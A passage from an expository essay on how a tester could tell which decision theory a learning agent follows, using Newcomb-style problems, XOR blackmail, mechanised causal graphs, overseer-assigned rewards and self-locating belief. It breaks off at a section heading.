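Conditioning on the observed choices favors machine 1, and intervening favors machine 2. The payout rates matter here, as they did for the cleaning robot. In the other version, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the greedy casino, each machine pays 15% of the time when gamblers choose and 30% of the time when a coin flip chooses for them. State inspectors who randomize find that the casino meets a legal minimum of 30%, while its customers win half as often. Conditioning and intervening give different payout rates in that version, but it can't separate EDT from CDT because the machines tie by both measures.

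A player can beat both rules by considering its own inclination. In the version with the table above, switching raises the win rate from 40% to 60% for a player drawn to machine 1, and from 15% to 30% for a player drawn to machine 2. Always switching wins 45% of the time overall, both in this version and in the greedy casino. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the greedy casino's machines tie on average even though one is better given the player's natural choice. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that the best policy that can take the inclination into account is never worse than the best one that ignores it, and that the two do equally well when no confounder is present.

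This makes the casino harder to use as a test. The agent can observe its inclination, so the inclination belongs in the o of both the EDT and the CDT formula. Once the agent has observed its inclination, its action gives no further evidence about drink or lights, and both theories recommend switching. The casino separates EDT from CDT only for a learner that doesn't see its own inclination, and even then the separation may not last. If the learner always plays machine 1 because other gamblers did well there, it wins 35% of the time rather than 40%, since drink and lights no longer influence its choice. If it updates on its own results, its estimates will move toward the coin-toss column.

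The simulations also show why a single success isn't enough to identify a decision theory. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm that draws a plausible payout rate for each machine, based on past results, and plays the machine with the higher draw. Over 1,000 plays in the version with the table, it won about 84 fewer times than a player who always knew the better machine. Always playing machine 2 would win about 75 fewer times. A variant that treated the inclination as an observation won about 13 fewer, and one that also used data from watching gamblers won about 5 fewer. The standard algorithm thus ends up playing roughly as CDT recommends. But its choices depend on its past results and its own random draws, so conditioning on its plays gives the same payout rates as intervening on them, and its preference for machine 2 isn't evidence that it reasons causally.

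### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail combines a predictor with a hidden fact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced it with an AI that trades shares and hears a rumor of a scandal. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent hears a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and greedy predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if it received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and the agent would pay, or if there are termites and the agent would refuse. The problem is named after the logical term "XOR" because the letter is sent when exactly one of "there are termites" and "the agent would pay" is true. The letter explains all this. In what follows, the predictor never errs and the letter has arrived.

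For EDT, paying means that there are no termites, and refusing means that there are:

- pay: −$1,000
- refuse: −$1,000,000

EDT recommends paying. For CDT, let t be the probability of termites now that the letter has come. Paying costs t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and refusing costs t × $1,000,000, so CDT recommends refusing. FDT compares the two policies before any letter arrives. Let r be the probability of termites at that point:

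- would pay: −r × 1,000,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000
- would refuse: −r × 1,000,000

FDT also recommends refusing. If r is 0.01, the policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and the policy of refusing costs $10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays in this problem even if it knows that it will pay. It refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero. So this problem, unlike the smoking lesion, doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance of itself.

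In a forum discussion under *Found Paper* (the gears to ascension, 2023), two commenters disagreed about which answer is right. Heighn laid out the four cases:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Being an agent that pays makes no difference if there are termites and costs $1,000 if there aren't, so Heighn concluded that paying is a mistake. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, replied that the problem begins when the letter arrives, which leaves only two of the four cases, and the one where the agent pays is far better. A tester doesn't have to take sides, because the theories recommend different actions whoever is right. But the argument does affect how to score results. If the tester counts only runs with a letter, paying looks better, because agents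 that pay lose $1,000 and agents that refuse lose $1,000,000, but refusing does better over all runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss mechanical blackmail, another problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about the agent, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the letter comes, paying does prevent the damage, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer doesn't target agents that would refuse. The two letters separate the three theories: EDT recommends paying both, CDT only the mechanical blackmailer, and FDT neither. Since both tests involve the same demand for $1,000, an agent with a general dislike of blackmail would refuse both times, which would look like FDT but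 not like CDT or EDT.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail depends too much on an exotic predictor, so they offer a case without one. Captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and it is red 90% of the time if the coin means torture and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Whenever the prisoner sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and then he forgets the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, he might be seeing a light he rigged himself, so the chance falls to between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying because it makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, while CDT and FDT don't recommend paying. The case relies on a disputed view of how to reason when one doesn't know which round it is. To remove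 the memory loss, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the prisoner with twins who are sure to choose alike.

### Mechanised causal graphs

For each of these problems, the answer depends on what the agent conditions on and where it intervenes. MacDermott and colleagues put all of this into one kind of diagram. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, such as the decision, the prediction and the utility. A mechanised causal graph adds a second variable for each event, called its mechanism, which fixes how the event responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects utility by two routes:

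- decision rule → decision → utility
- decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → utility

An EDT agent conditions on its decision, which is evidence about its rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on its decision, which cuts the arrow from rule to decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on its rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

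In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees the prediction, so the graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the decision. An EDT agent conditions on what it sees, which blocks the route through the prediction, but FDT doesn't condition on observations, so the route stays open. The graph for the twin dilemma can be drawn either physically, with the shared source code affecting each twin's rule separately, or logically, with the agent's rule affecting the twin's rule directly.

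MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories, each a different operation on these graphs. The first three are updateful, the opposite of updateless, which means that an agent following one of them evaluates an action in light of what it has observed.

- EDT: E[U | a, o]
- CDT: E[U | do(a), o] in a physical causal model
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(a), o] in a logical causal model
- Updateless EDT: E[U | rule]
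- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(rule)] in a physical causal model
- FDT: E[U | do(rule)] in a logical causal model

They recommend the following:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
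| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT shows why a tester needs copies as well as predictors. If the agent's rule had been different, ordinary physical causation would have led a predictor that had studied it to make a different prediction, so updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But physically changing the agent's rule would not change its twin's rule, so updateless CDT recommends defecting in the twin dilemma. The two problems separate the three main theories in the same way, so the difference between the problems appears only when this fourth theory is included.

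### Using the table as a test

If a learner takes one box in Newcomb's problem, takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb and cooperates with its twin, its choices match both EDT and updateful FDT. The three problems divide the six theories into four groups: EDT with updateful FDT, updateless EDT with FDT, and each version of CDT by itself.

Transparent Newcomb and the twin dilemma alone would produce the same four groups. The ordinary Newcomb problem is still a useful check, because a learner that takes both boxes there should also take both in transparent Newcomb and defect against its twin. Three problems with two options each allow eight patterns of choices, four of which fit no theory in the table, so a learner that chose by tossing a fair coin would match one of the groups half the time. A tester should run each problem many times, with different wordings and payoffs, before taking a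 match seriously.

XOR blackmail can distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, but the result depends on how updateful FDT is defined. MacDermott and colleagues write that the two "intuitively disagree" there, and they do if the updateful FDT agent updates on the letter first. It then treats the letter and the chance of termites as fixed while it compares paying with refusing, so it refuses. By the usual convention for Pearl's do operator, however, E[U | do(a), o] means supposing the action first and then conditioning on the observation. In the logical model, the action affects the prediction and the prediction affects the letter. If the agent supposes that it pays and then conditions on the letter, it concludes that there are no termites, so it pays, as an EDT agent would. A tester therefore has to specify which version of updateful FDT the test is for before using XOR blackmail here. The order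 makes no difference for CDT, because the letter isn't an effect of the action in the physical model.

In XOR blackmail, EDT is the only one of the six theories that recommends paying, if updateful FDT is read as refusing. An updateless EDT agent refuses because it evaluates its rule before any letter comes, and at that point the rule is no evidence about termites. Adding XOR blackmail to the test set separates the theories into five groups. Only five of the sixteen possible patterns of choices now match a theory, so a learner that chose by coin toss would match one about 31% of the time.

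That leaves updateless EDT and FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think these seem to diverge only in problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT conditions on a rule and FDT intervenes on it, so they can disagree only if something correlates with the whole rule without depending on it. The lesion meets this condition if people who have it tend to follow a different rule from people who don't. The casino problem has no such correlation, because drink and blinking lights vary from one play to the next while the rule stays the same. An agent that already knows which rule it follows also learns nothing new from the correlation, so the theories can disagree only if the agent doesn't know its own rule. This is close to Eells's objection. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, including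 for analyzing the incentives of machine learning systems. A tester who finds the FDT pattern should therefore report "updateless EDT or FDT".

### Predictions that the agent can falsify

Some philosophers doubt that transparent Newcomb is a well-defined problem. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take one box, with no further condition. An agent could follow the rule "take one box if the million is missing, and both if it is there". If the predictor predicts one box, it adds the million and the agent takes both. If it predicts both, it leaves the million out and the agent takes one. The prediction is wrong either way, so nobody can build a predictor that is 99% accurate about this agent.

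MacDermott and colleagues describe two earlier repairs. One bans rules of this kind, and the other has the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing, such as a full box. They generalize the second repair by requiring the prediction to depend on the agent's decision rule and never on its decision. In the flawed version, the decision and the prediction affect each other, so the graph contains a loop. Making the prediction depend on the rule removes the loop and lets the tester choose any accuracy. The contrary agent is now easy to predict. It would take both boxes on seeing a million, so the predictor leaves the million out, and the agent takes the empty box and gets nothing.

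They stress that the flawed version fails even if it specifies only a correlation and no causation, with the box full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. The contrary agent breaks that correlation too. A tester who specifies a problem only by its statistics can therefore describe one that no program could implement for every learner.

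The repair can be hard to apply, because the prediction may concern a situation that never comes up. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million almost never sees it. With a perfect predictor, an agent that refuses mechanical blackmail never gets the letter. The tester can run a copy of the learner on the missing observation. This is easy with a program, but the learner may suspect that it is in such a run. Or the tester can use an imperfect predictor. JBlack describes a small example in a comment on the post by the gears to ascension. A transparent box holds $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. If the predictor expects the agent to take the money when it sees $1, it puts in $1 with probability 0.99 and $100 otherwise. If it expects the agent to leave the $1, it reverses these probabilities. An agent that always takes the money, as EDT and CDT recommend,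 makes $1.99 on average. One that leaves $1 and takes $100, as FDT recommends, makes $99. Every agent sees each amount at least 1% of the time, so the tester eventually observes what it does with both.

Noise can serve the same purpose in XOR blackmail. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and termites have a prior probability of 1%, an agent that would refuse to pay sometimes gets the letter when its house has no termites. Under EDT, the expected cost given the letter is about $500,000 for refusing and about $1,100 for paying, so EDT still recommends paying.

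### What a test for FDT has to supply

A learner can follow a theory only if it can get the information the theory requires. MacDermott and colleagues explain how an agent could do this for most of the six theories. For EDT, it can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, it needs an experiment that assigns actions to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For updateless CDT, it needs a similar experiment that assigns whole decision rules instead of actions. They admit, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that they have no procedure for FDT.

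This affects how a tester should interpret both defection and cooperation. A learner that defects against its twin may still be choosing by FDT's formula while believing that the twin's choice is independent of its own. The tester can't fault it for that belief, because nobody knows how to collect the evidence that would correct it. If a learner comes to cooperate after many rounds in which its twin made the same choice as it did, it has learned from a correlation. Updateless EDT can use that correlation directly, but FDT also needs the claim that one rule depends on the other, which the record of past rounds doesn't contain.

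Exact copies are a partial exception. If two machines load their program from the same file, a tester can edit the file at random and record what both machines do. If we treat the file as the agent's decision rule, this physical experiment measures the dependence that matters to FDT. But the method doesn't extend to a predictor that reasons about the program without running it, or to a twin with similar code from another source. In those cases the tester still has to stipulate the dependence, so the test can show only whether the learner acts on a dependence it has been told about, not whether it would recognize one by itself.

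## Controlling for the learner's beliefs and goals

The recommendations in the last section assume an agent that believes the problem's description of the predictor and wants only the money. A learner may doubt the description or want something besides the money, and its choice may then fit a theory it doesn't follow.

### Odd beliefs and extra goals

A CDT agent takes one box if it sees even a small chance that its choice affects what is in the opaque box. Suppose it gives probability c to the experimenter secretly filling or emptying the box after seeing the choice, and otherwise believes that the contents are already fixed. It then expects one-boxing to cause an average gain of c × $1,000,000 at a cost of $1,000. It takes one box whenever c is above 0.001, so a probability of one in 500 would make it look like an EDT agent.

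The agent may also have an unusual concept of causation. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) mentions proposals to redefine causation so that the dependence between two copies of a program counts as causal. A CDT agent with that concept could cooperate with its copy.

An EDT agent takes both boxes if it doubts the predictor enough. Suppose the tester says the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent believes this with probability d and otherwise treats the prediction as a coin toss. The agent then estimates the predictor's accuracy as 0.5 + 0.49 × d. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends taking one box if this estimate is above 0.5005, which is the case when d is above about 0.001. So only an agent that gives the tester's claim almost no credence would take both boxes for this reason.

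Changing the prizes makes one of these explanations less plausible and the other more plausible. If the transparent box holds $500,000, a CDT agent takes one box only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its choice affects what is in the other box. But an EDT agent takes both boxes if it gives the tester's claim a probability below 51%. No choice of prizes rules out both explanations, so the tester has to check the agent's beliefs separately.

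A learner's goals can mislead the tester in the same way. An agent that values being a one-boxer at more than $1,000 takes one box under any theory, because one-boxing is then better whatever the box contains. For the same reason, it leaves the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. If it follows CDT and has no special liking for cooperation, it still defects against its twin, so its choices match those of updateless CDT in the table of six theories. The tester can detect such a goal by letting a coin toss decide whether the opaque box is full. All six theories then recommend taking both boxes, so a learner that still takes one either wants something besides the money or doesn't believe that the coin decides what is in the box.

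### Agents that know their own inclinations

An EDT agent also takes both boxes if it already knows whatever it would have learned from its choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a tickle in the left little finger, which a person feels only if the million is in the box. Once she notices whether she feels the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. The same can happen with a weaker signal. If an agent knows enough about itself to estimate a 20% chance of a full box whatever it does next, EDT values one box at $200,000 and both boxes at $201,000. Neal's philosophy student, who can work out that the box is empty, is in a similar position.

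Eells argued that a rational agent always has such a signal in its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Whatever makes the agent predictable must influence its choice through those beliefs and desires. If the agent knows them, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT agrees with CDT.

One reply is that agents may not know their own inclinations. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, grants that an agent can learn a lot about itself but denies that rationality requires it to. He also doubts that a rational agent must see its choices as the product of its beliefs, desires and deliberation alone. It might think, for instance, that space aliens secretly influence its choice in 1% of the problems it faces.

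Armendt's main objection uses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner may fail to carry out his choice and the two prisoners' slips tend to coincide. Beliefs and desires don't cause these slips, so knowing the prisoners' beliefs and desires doesn't remove the correlation, and EDT still recommends cooperating. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defend EDT by arguing that the more an agent expects its slips to be correlated in this way, the less its problem is one of rational choice. Armendt replies that deliberation is pointless only if the slips make one action inevitable.

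A tester can create the same situation with a program that chooses at random. Suppose a learner knows that its policy is to take one box with probability 0.7, and the predictor reads this policy and fills the box with probability 0.7. The learner's action then gives it no new evidence about the box, so EDT values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $701,000. If the predictor also knows the random number that will determine the action, it can predict the action itself. One-boxing is then evidence that the box is full, even for a learner that knows its policy, so EDT recommends taking one box.

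An agent may also have to choose before it has finished learning about itself. Brian Skyrms modeled an EDT agent that keeps shifting its probability of two-boxing toward whichever option currently looks better. One-boxing looks better as long as the agent's probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes, where 0.001 is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Skyrms assumed that this difference in probability shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure what it will do. An undecided agent therefore moves toward one-boxing but never becomes certain of it, because the options tie when the difference falls to 0.001. An agent that starts out nearly sure of two-boxing becomes certain of it.

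Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the difference shrinks as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is becoming sure of its choice, and doesn't grow back. It eventually drops below 0.001, and the agent settles on taking both boxes. He concludes that EDT and CDT then conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as with slips. In either model, an EDT learner's choice can depend on when it stops deliberating, and in Skyrms's model it can also depend on where it starts.

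### Working backward from preferences

A tester might hope to infer the learner's beliefs and goals from its choices, and several representation theorems seem to make this possible. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A typical axiom is that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

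Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem separates states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes. An act is any function from states to outcomes, and the agent has preferences over all such acts. Only one set of probabilities fits these preferences, and only one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale. Preferences between bets constrain the probabilities, because an agent that would rather win a prize if a box is full than win the same prize if it is empty must think the box is more likely to be full.

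But the tester has to choose the states. If the states are "full" and "empty", Savage's formula gives CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities p and 1 − p, the same formula gives EDT's expected utilities. So the tester can't use the theorem to find out which theory the learner follows, because the answer depends on which states the tester chose.

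Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework that suits EDT better. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and the agent ranks them by how welcome the news would be that they are true. Here the preferences don't determine the probabilities. If C gives the agent's probabilities and V its utilities, with zero as the value of its overall prospects, then for some numbers k, writing m for 1 + k × V(X), an agent with these attitudes has the same preferences:

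- probability of X: m × C(X)
- utility of X: (1 + k) × V(X) / m

For example, suppose an EDT agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, and values every dollar equally. If its utilities are scaled so that the best payout is 1 and the worst is −1, and k is 0.5, the same preferences also fit an agent that thinks the predictor is right about 96% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers. This second agent values the transparent $1,000 about nine times as much when the opaque box is empty as when it is full. A tester who knows that the learner values every dollar equally can rule out the second description.

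Preferences over enough propositions could still reveal the learner's decision theory. Armendt argues that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem violates Impartiality, a Jeffrey–Bolker axiom. To test whether two incompatible, equally ranked propositions are equally probable, one can join each with "or" to the same third proposition and check whether the agent ranks the two combinations equally. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition one uses.

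Armendt adds an unlikely, unrelated windfall of $1,000 to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects one-boxing, taking both boxes without the windfall pays the same as taking one box with it, so a CDT agent ranks these equally. He then uses "or" to combine each of the two with the same third proposition, and finds that the tie survives with one such proposition but breaks with another. If he is right, no assignment of probabilities and utilities could make this agent's preferences fit EDT. But a tester can't offer these "or" propositions as actions, so they would have to rely on the learner's reports of its preferences.

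Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, proves a more general theorem. It starts from judgments of what is more likely and what is preferable, each under some supposition, and the expected utility of an act a is

Σ P(outcome, supposing a) × U(outcome)

EDT and CDT are both special cases, where EDT supposes an act by conditioning on it and CDT by intervening. The likelihood judgments also remove the ambiguity in Bolker's result. But the tester has to collect these judgments as extra data, and a learner may give a different probability for a full box depending on whether it supposes one-boxing as news or as an intervention.

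### Do choices fix beliefs and desires?

David Lewis argued that even all the choices an agent would make leave its beliefs and desires largely undetermined. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* (Schwarz 2012) reconstructs his argument. In EDT, the value of an act is an average over the possible worlds in which the agent performs it. Moving probability among these worlds doesn't change any choice if their utilities are adjusted to keep the average the same. For example, an agent that thinks one-boxing means a 90% chance of $1,000,000 values one-boxing at $900,000. So does an agent that is certain the box will be empty if it one-boxes, but for some reason values going home with an empty box at $900,000.

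To address this with Savage's bets, the tester could let the second agent choose between a prize if the box is full and the same prize if it is empty. But an agent with strange enough desires could value the prize differently depending on how it won it. According to Schwarz, the two sides differ over what acts and outcomes are. Savage assumes that for any outcome, some act guarantees it, and that a bet can yield exactly the same outcome as a sure thing. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, a bet and a sure thing can't yield the same outcome, because the history includes which one the agent chose.

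Schwarz leaves the question open. He notes that Lewis's argument doesn't carry over directly to CDT, which uses the same state probabilities for every act, but he would find it odd if choices fixed everything under CDT and very little under EDT. He suggests that recovering beliefs from bets under CDT might not require much more, perhaps only the assumption that a state's utility generally doesn't depend on the choices that led to it. An agent that values being a one-boxer violates this assumption, so a tester who relies on bets is already assuming something about the learner's goals.

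### When an overseer assigns the reward

The goals of a reinforcement learner might seem easier to establish, since someone else supplies its rewards. But whoever computes the rewards may also be using a decision theory. Oesterheld studies approval-directed agents, which choose actions to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer could be a person or a piece of software. It cares about some utility U, observes the action a and perhaps something else about the world, o, and gives a score equal to its own estimate of U:

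- EDT overseer: score = E[U | a, o]
- CDT overseer: score = E[U | do(a), o]

The agent in turn maximizes either E[score | a] or E[score | do(a)]. Oesterheld shows which theory describes the resulting behavior with respect to U in two extreme cases:

| What the overseer's estimate depends on | Agent's theory | Result with EDT overseer | Result with CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its observation of the world | EDT | EDT | EDT |
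| Its observation of the world | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| The agent's action | EDT | EDT | CDT |
| The agent's action | CDT | EDT | CDT |

In the first case, the overseer sees how much money the agent got. Knowing the action then doesn't change the overseer's estimate, so E[U | a, o] and E[U | do(a), o] both equal E[U | o]. Both kinds of overseer give the same score, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does.

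In the second case, the overseer sees only the action and never the money, so the observation drops out of both of its formulas. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an EDT overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A CDT overseer that thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. Whichever overseer assigns the scores, an EDT agent and a CDT agent both choose the action with the higher score, because the score depends only on the action.

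In the second case, a CDT overseer accepts E[U | a, o] as the most accurate estimate of what the agent achieved, but scoring by that estimate makes the agent behave like an EDT agent. To get the behavior it considers rational, the overseer has to give scores it considers inaccurate.

The results assume that the agent knows which case it is in. When the overseer uses both the agent's action and its own observation of the world, Oesterheld advises designers to align the agent's and the overseer's decision theories. A tester who wants to learn the agent's theory should base the reward on the actual payout. If people instead grade a learner's answers to imaginary Newcomb problems, there is no actual payout, and the learner's one-boxing may reflect the graders' theory. Oesterheld considers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leaves open which theory the learning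 algorithms themselves follow.

### Controls for a tester

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes to study decision theories as pharmacists study drugs, by varying the theory and holding everything else fixed. He wants to find out which theories bring the most success, and he uses thought experiments, in which he can stipulate that an agent's probabilities match the real chances. Someone testing an actual learner has to make its probabilities match the chances or measure how far off they are.

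The tester can reduce the learner's doubt about the predictor by showing it the predictor's record. A learner with no initial opinion about the predictor's accuracy (a uniform prior) that sees 90 correct predictions in 100 will estimate the accuracy at 91/102, or about 0.89. The record should include many agents that took both boxes, because otherwise the learner can't estimate what happens to them. The learner may still consider itself an exception, or suspect that it is inside the predictor's simulation. If the record includes the learner's own earlier rounds, the learner may also discover its inclinations and stop treating its action as evidence about the prediction.

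A record of correct predictions leaves open whether the learner's action causes the box to be filled. To test this, the tester can add rounds in which a coin tossed after the prediction picks the action. The predictor is right in only half of those rounds, which shows that the action by itself doesn't fill the box. A learner could still believe that its own choices affect the box, even if coin tosses don't.

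The tester can also elicit the learner's probabilities separately, by asking for them or offering small side bets on the contents of the box. One good time to do this is after the learner has chosen but before anyone opens the box. As Oesterheld points out, someone who takes both boxes because of CDT, and not because they doubt the predictor, should then expect to get only $1,000. But the probability a learner reports may not be the one it acts on. Side bets avoid this problem only if the learner cares about the prizes in the ordinary way. Any question about the learner's own likely choice may also prompt it to examine its inclinations.

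A tester can vary the payoffs to find the learner's switching point, the amount in the transparent box above which it takes both boxes. For an EDT agent, this is (2p − 1) times the amount in the opaque box, where p is the predictor's accuracy. If the opaque box holds $1 million, a switching point of $800,000 fits an EDT agent with p = 0.9, but it also fits a CDT agent that values being a one-boxer at $800,000. The tester can distinguish the two by doubling the amount in the opaque box or changing the predictor's accuracy, since either change would move only the EDT agent's switching point.

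The last control is to vary the causal story and keep the correlation fixed. In one version the predictor fills the box before the choice. In another, a machine fills it afterward and matches the choice equally often. Five kinds of learner would have these switching points, if each values every dollar alike:

| Learner | p = 0.9, $1 million | p = 0.9, $2 million | p = 0.7, $1 million | p = 0.9, $1 million, filled afterward |
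|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $800,000 | $1,600,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| CDT | $0 | $0 | $0 | $800,000 |
| CDT, thinks its choice causes the prediction | $800,000 | $1,600,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| CDT, values being a one-boxer at $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| EDT, knows the inclinations that the predictor reads | $0 | $0 | $0 | $800,000 |

The first and third learners have the same switching points throughout, but the rounds with a coin can distinguish them. Before such a round, the tester asks how likely a full box is if the coin picks one-boxing. The mistaken CDT learner answers 90%. The EDT learner gives the same answer whichever action the coin picks, because a random action is no evidence about an earlier prediction. A learner that ignores causal stories would also match the first row, so the tester has to check that the learner understood how the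 versions differ.

The second and fifth learners also behave the same way throughout, because varying the story doesn't remove an EDT learner's self-knowledge. The tester can tell them apart by using the predictor that knows the random number behind the learner's action. The EDT learner should then start taking one box, while the CDT learner should keep taking both. This works only if the learner chooses partly at random and believes that the predictor knows the number.

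## Controlling for simulation and memory loss

An easy way to predict a program's behavior is to run a copy of it. A learner that knows this may be unsure whether it is the copy. CDT can then recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the learner makes no mistake about causes and values only the money. Memory loss creates a similar uncertainty, because a learner that has forgotten its earlier choices may not know which choice it is facing.

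### The simulation argument for one-boxing

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent facing the two boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if the simulation takes one box. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Let s be the probability it gives to being the simulation, and suppose it cares about how much money the real agent gets. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box, which gains the real agent $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box only loses $1,000. For CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

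s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000 = s × 1,001,000 − 1,000

This is positive when s is above 1/1001. At s = 1/2, it is $499,500.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer credit the argument to several people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who made it in 2005. They contrast it with theories like FDT, in which a single choice determines both the prediction and the real action. The CDT agent in this argument thinks it influences only one of these, and doesn't know which.

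The argument depends on the assumption about what the agent cares about. A simulated agent that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing from a full box in the real world, so CDT would still recommend taking both boxes.

The same belief changes CDT's recommendation in transparent Newcomb. The forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT* points out that an agent that might be in the predictor's simulation can't be sure that a box is full just because it looks full. Suppose the agent plans to leave the $1,000 and the predictor is perfect. The agent sees the million once in the simulation and once in reality, so it might set s at 1/2. If the agent is simulated, leaving the $1,000 gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If it is real, leaving the $1,000 loses that amount. The expected advantage of leaving it is 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,000, so CDT now recommends leaving it, as FDT does.

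In XOR blackmail, CDT recommends refusing with or without this belief. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, its recommendation depends on whose payoff the agent wants to increase. An agent that wants the reward for itself, whichever twin it is, still defects. But suppose both twins want to increase the first twin's payoff, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either twin. Cooperating then has a 50% chance of lowering that payoff by 1 and a 50% chance of raising it by 2, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent with these beliefs and goals makes all the choices that a tester would otherwise attribute to "updateless EDT or FDT".

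### Two rules for self-locating belief

How large should s be? This is a question about self-locating belief, a belief about which of several indistinguishable situations, moments or copies one is in. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. After heads they wake her once, and after tails they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? There are two main answers:

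- **Self-indication assumption (SIA):** The probability of being in a situation is proportional to the expected number of times one is in it. Beauty expects half a waking after heads and one waking after tails, so her probability of heads is 1/3.
- **Self-sampling assumption (SSA):** Each possible history keeps its ordinary probability, given that one's present observation occurs in it at least once. One then divides that probability equally among the moments in the history when one observes this. Beauty is sure to wake after either result, so her probability of heads stays at 1/2.

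This is one of several versions of SSA, and some authors call it double halfing.

Cooper and colleagues apply both rules to a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it simulates the agent and uses the simulation's choice as its prediction. The agent might therefore be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. SIA gives each of these situations a probability of 1/3, so s is 1/3. SSA gives heads 1/2 and splits the other half equally between the two tails situations, so s is 1/4. Both values are far above 1/1001.

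More generally, a predictor with accuracy p could simulate the agent with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise guess at random. Write m for 2p − 1. Then s is m/(1 + m) under SIA and m/2 under SSA. If the opaque box may hold M dollars, the CDT agent's switching point is:

- SIA: m × M
- SSA: m × M / (2 − m)

With SIA, the CDT agent switches at (2p − 1) × M, as an EDT agent does, so a tester can't distinguish the two by varying the prizes and the predictor's accuracy. Filling the box after the choice doesn't help either, because both agents then take one box up to the same amount. With SSA, the CDT agent's switching point differs from the EDT agent's unless the predictor is perfect. For a 90% accurate predictor and a $1 million prize, it is about $667,000 instead of $800,000.

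### The absent-minded driver

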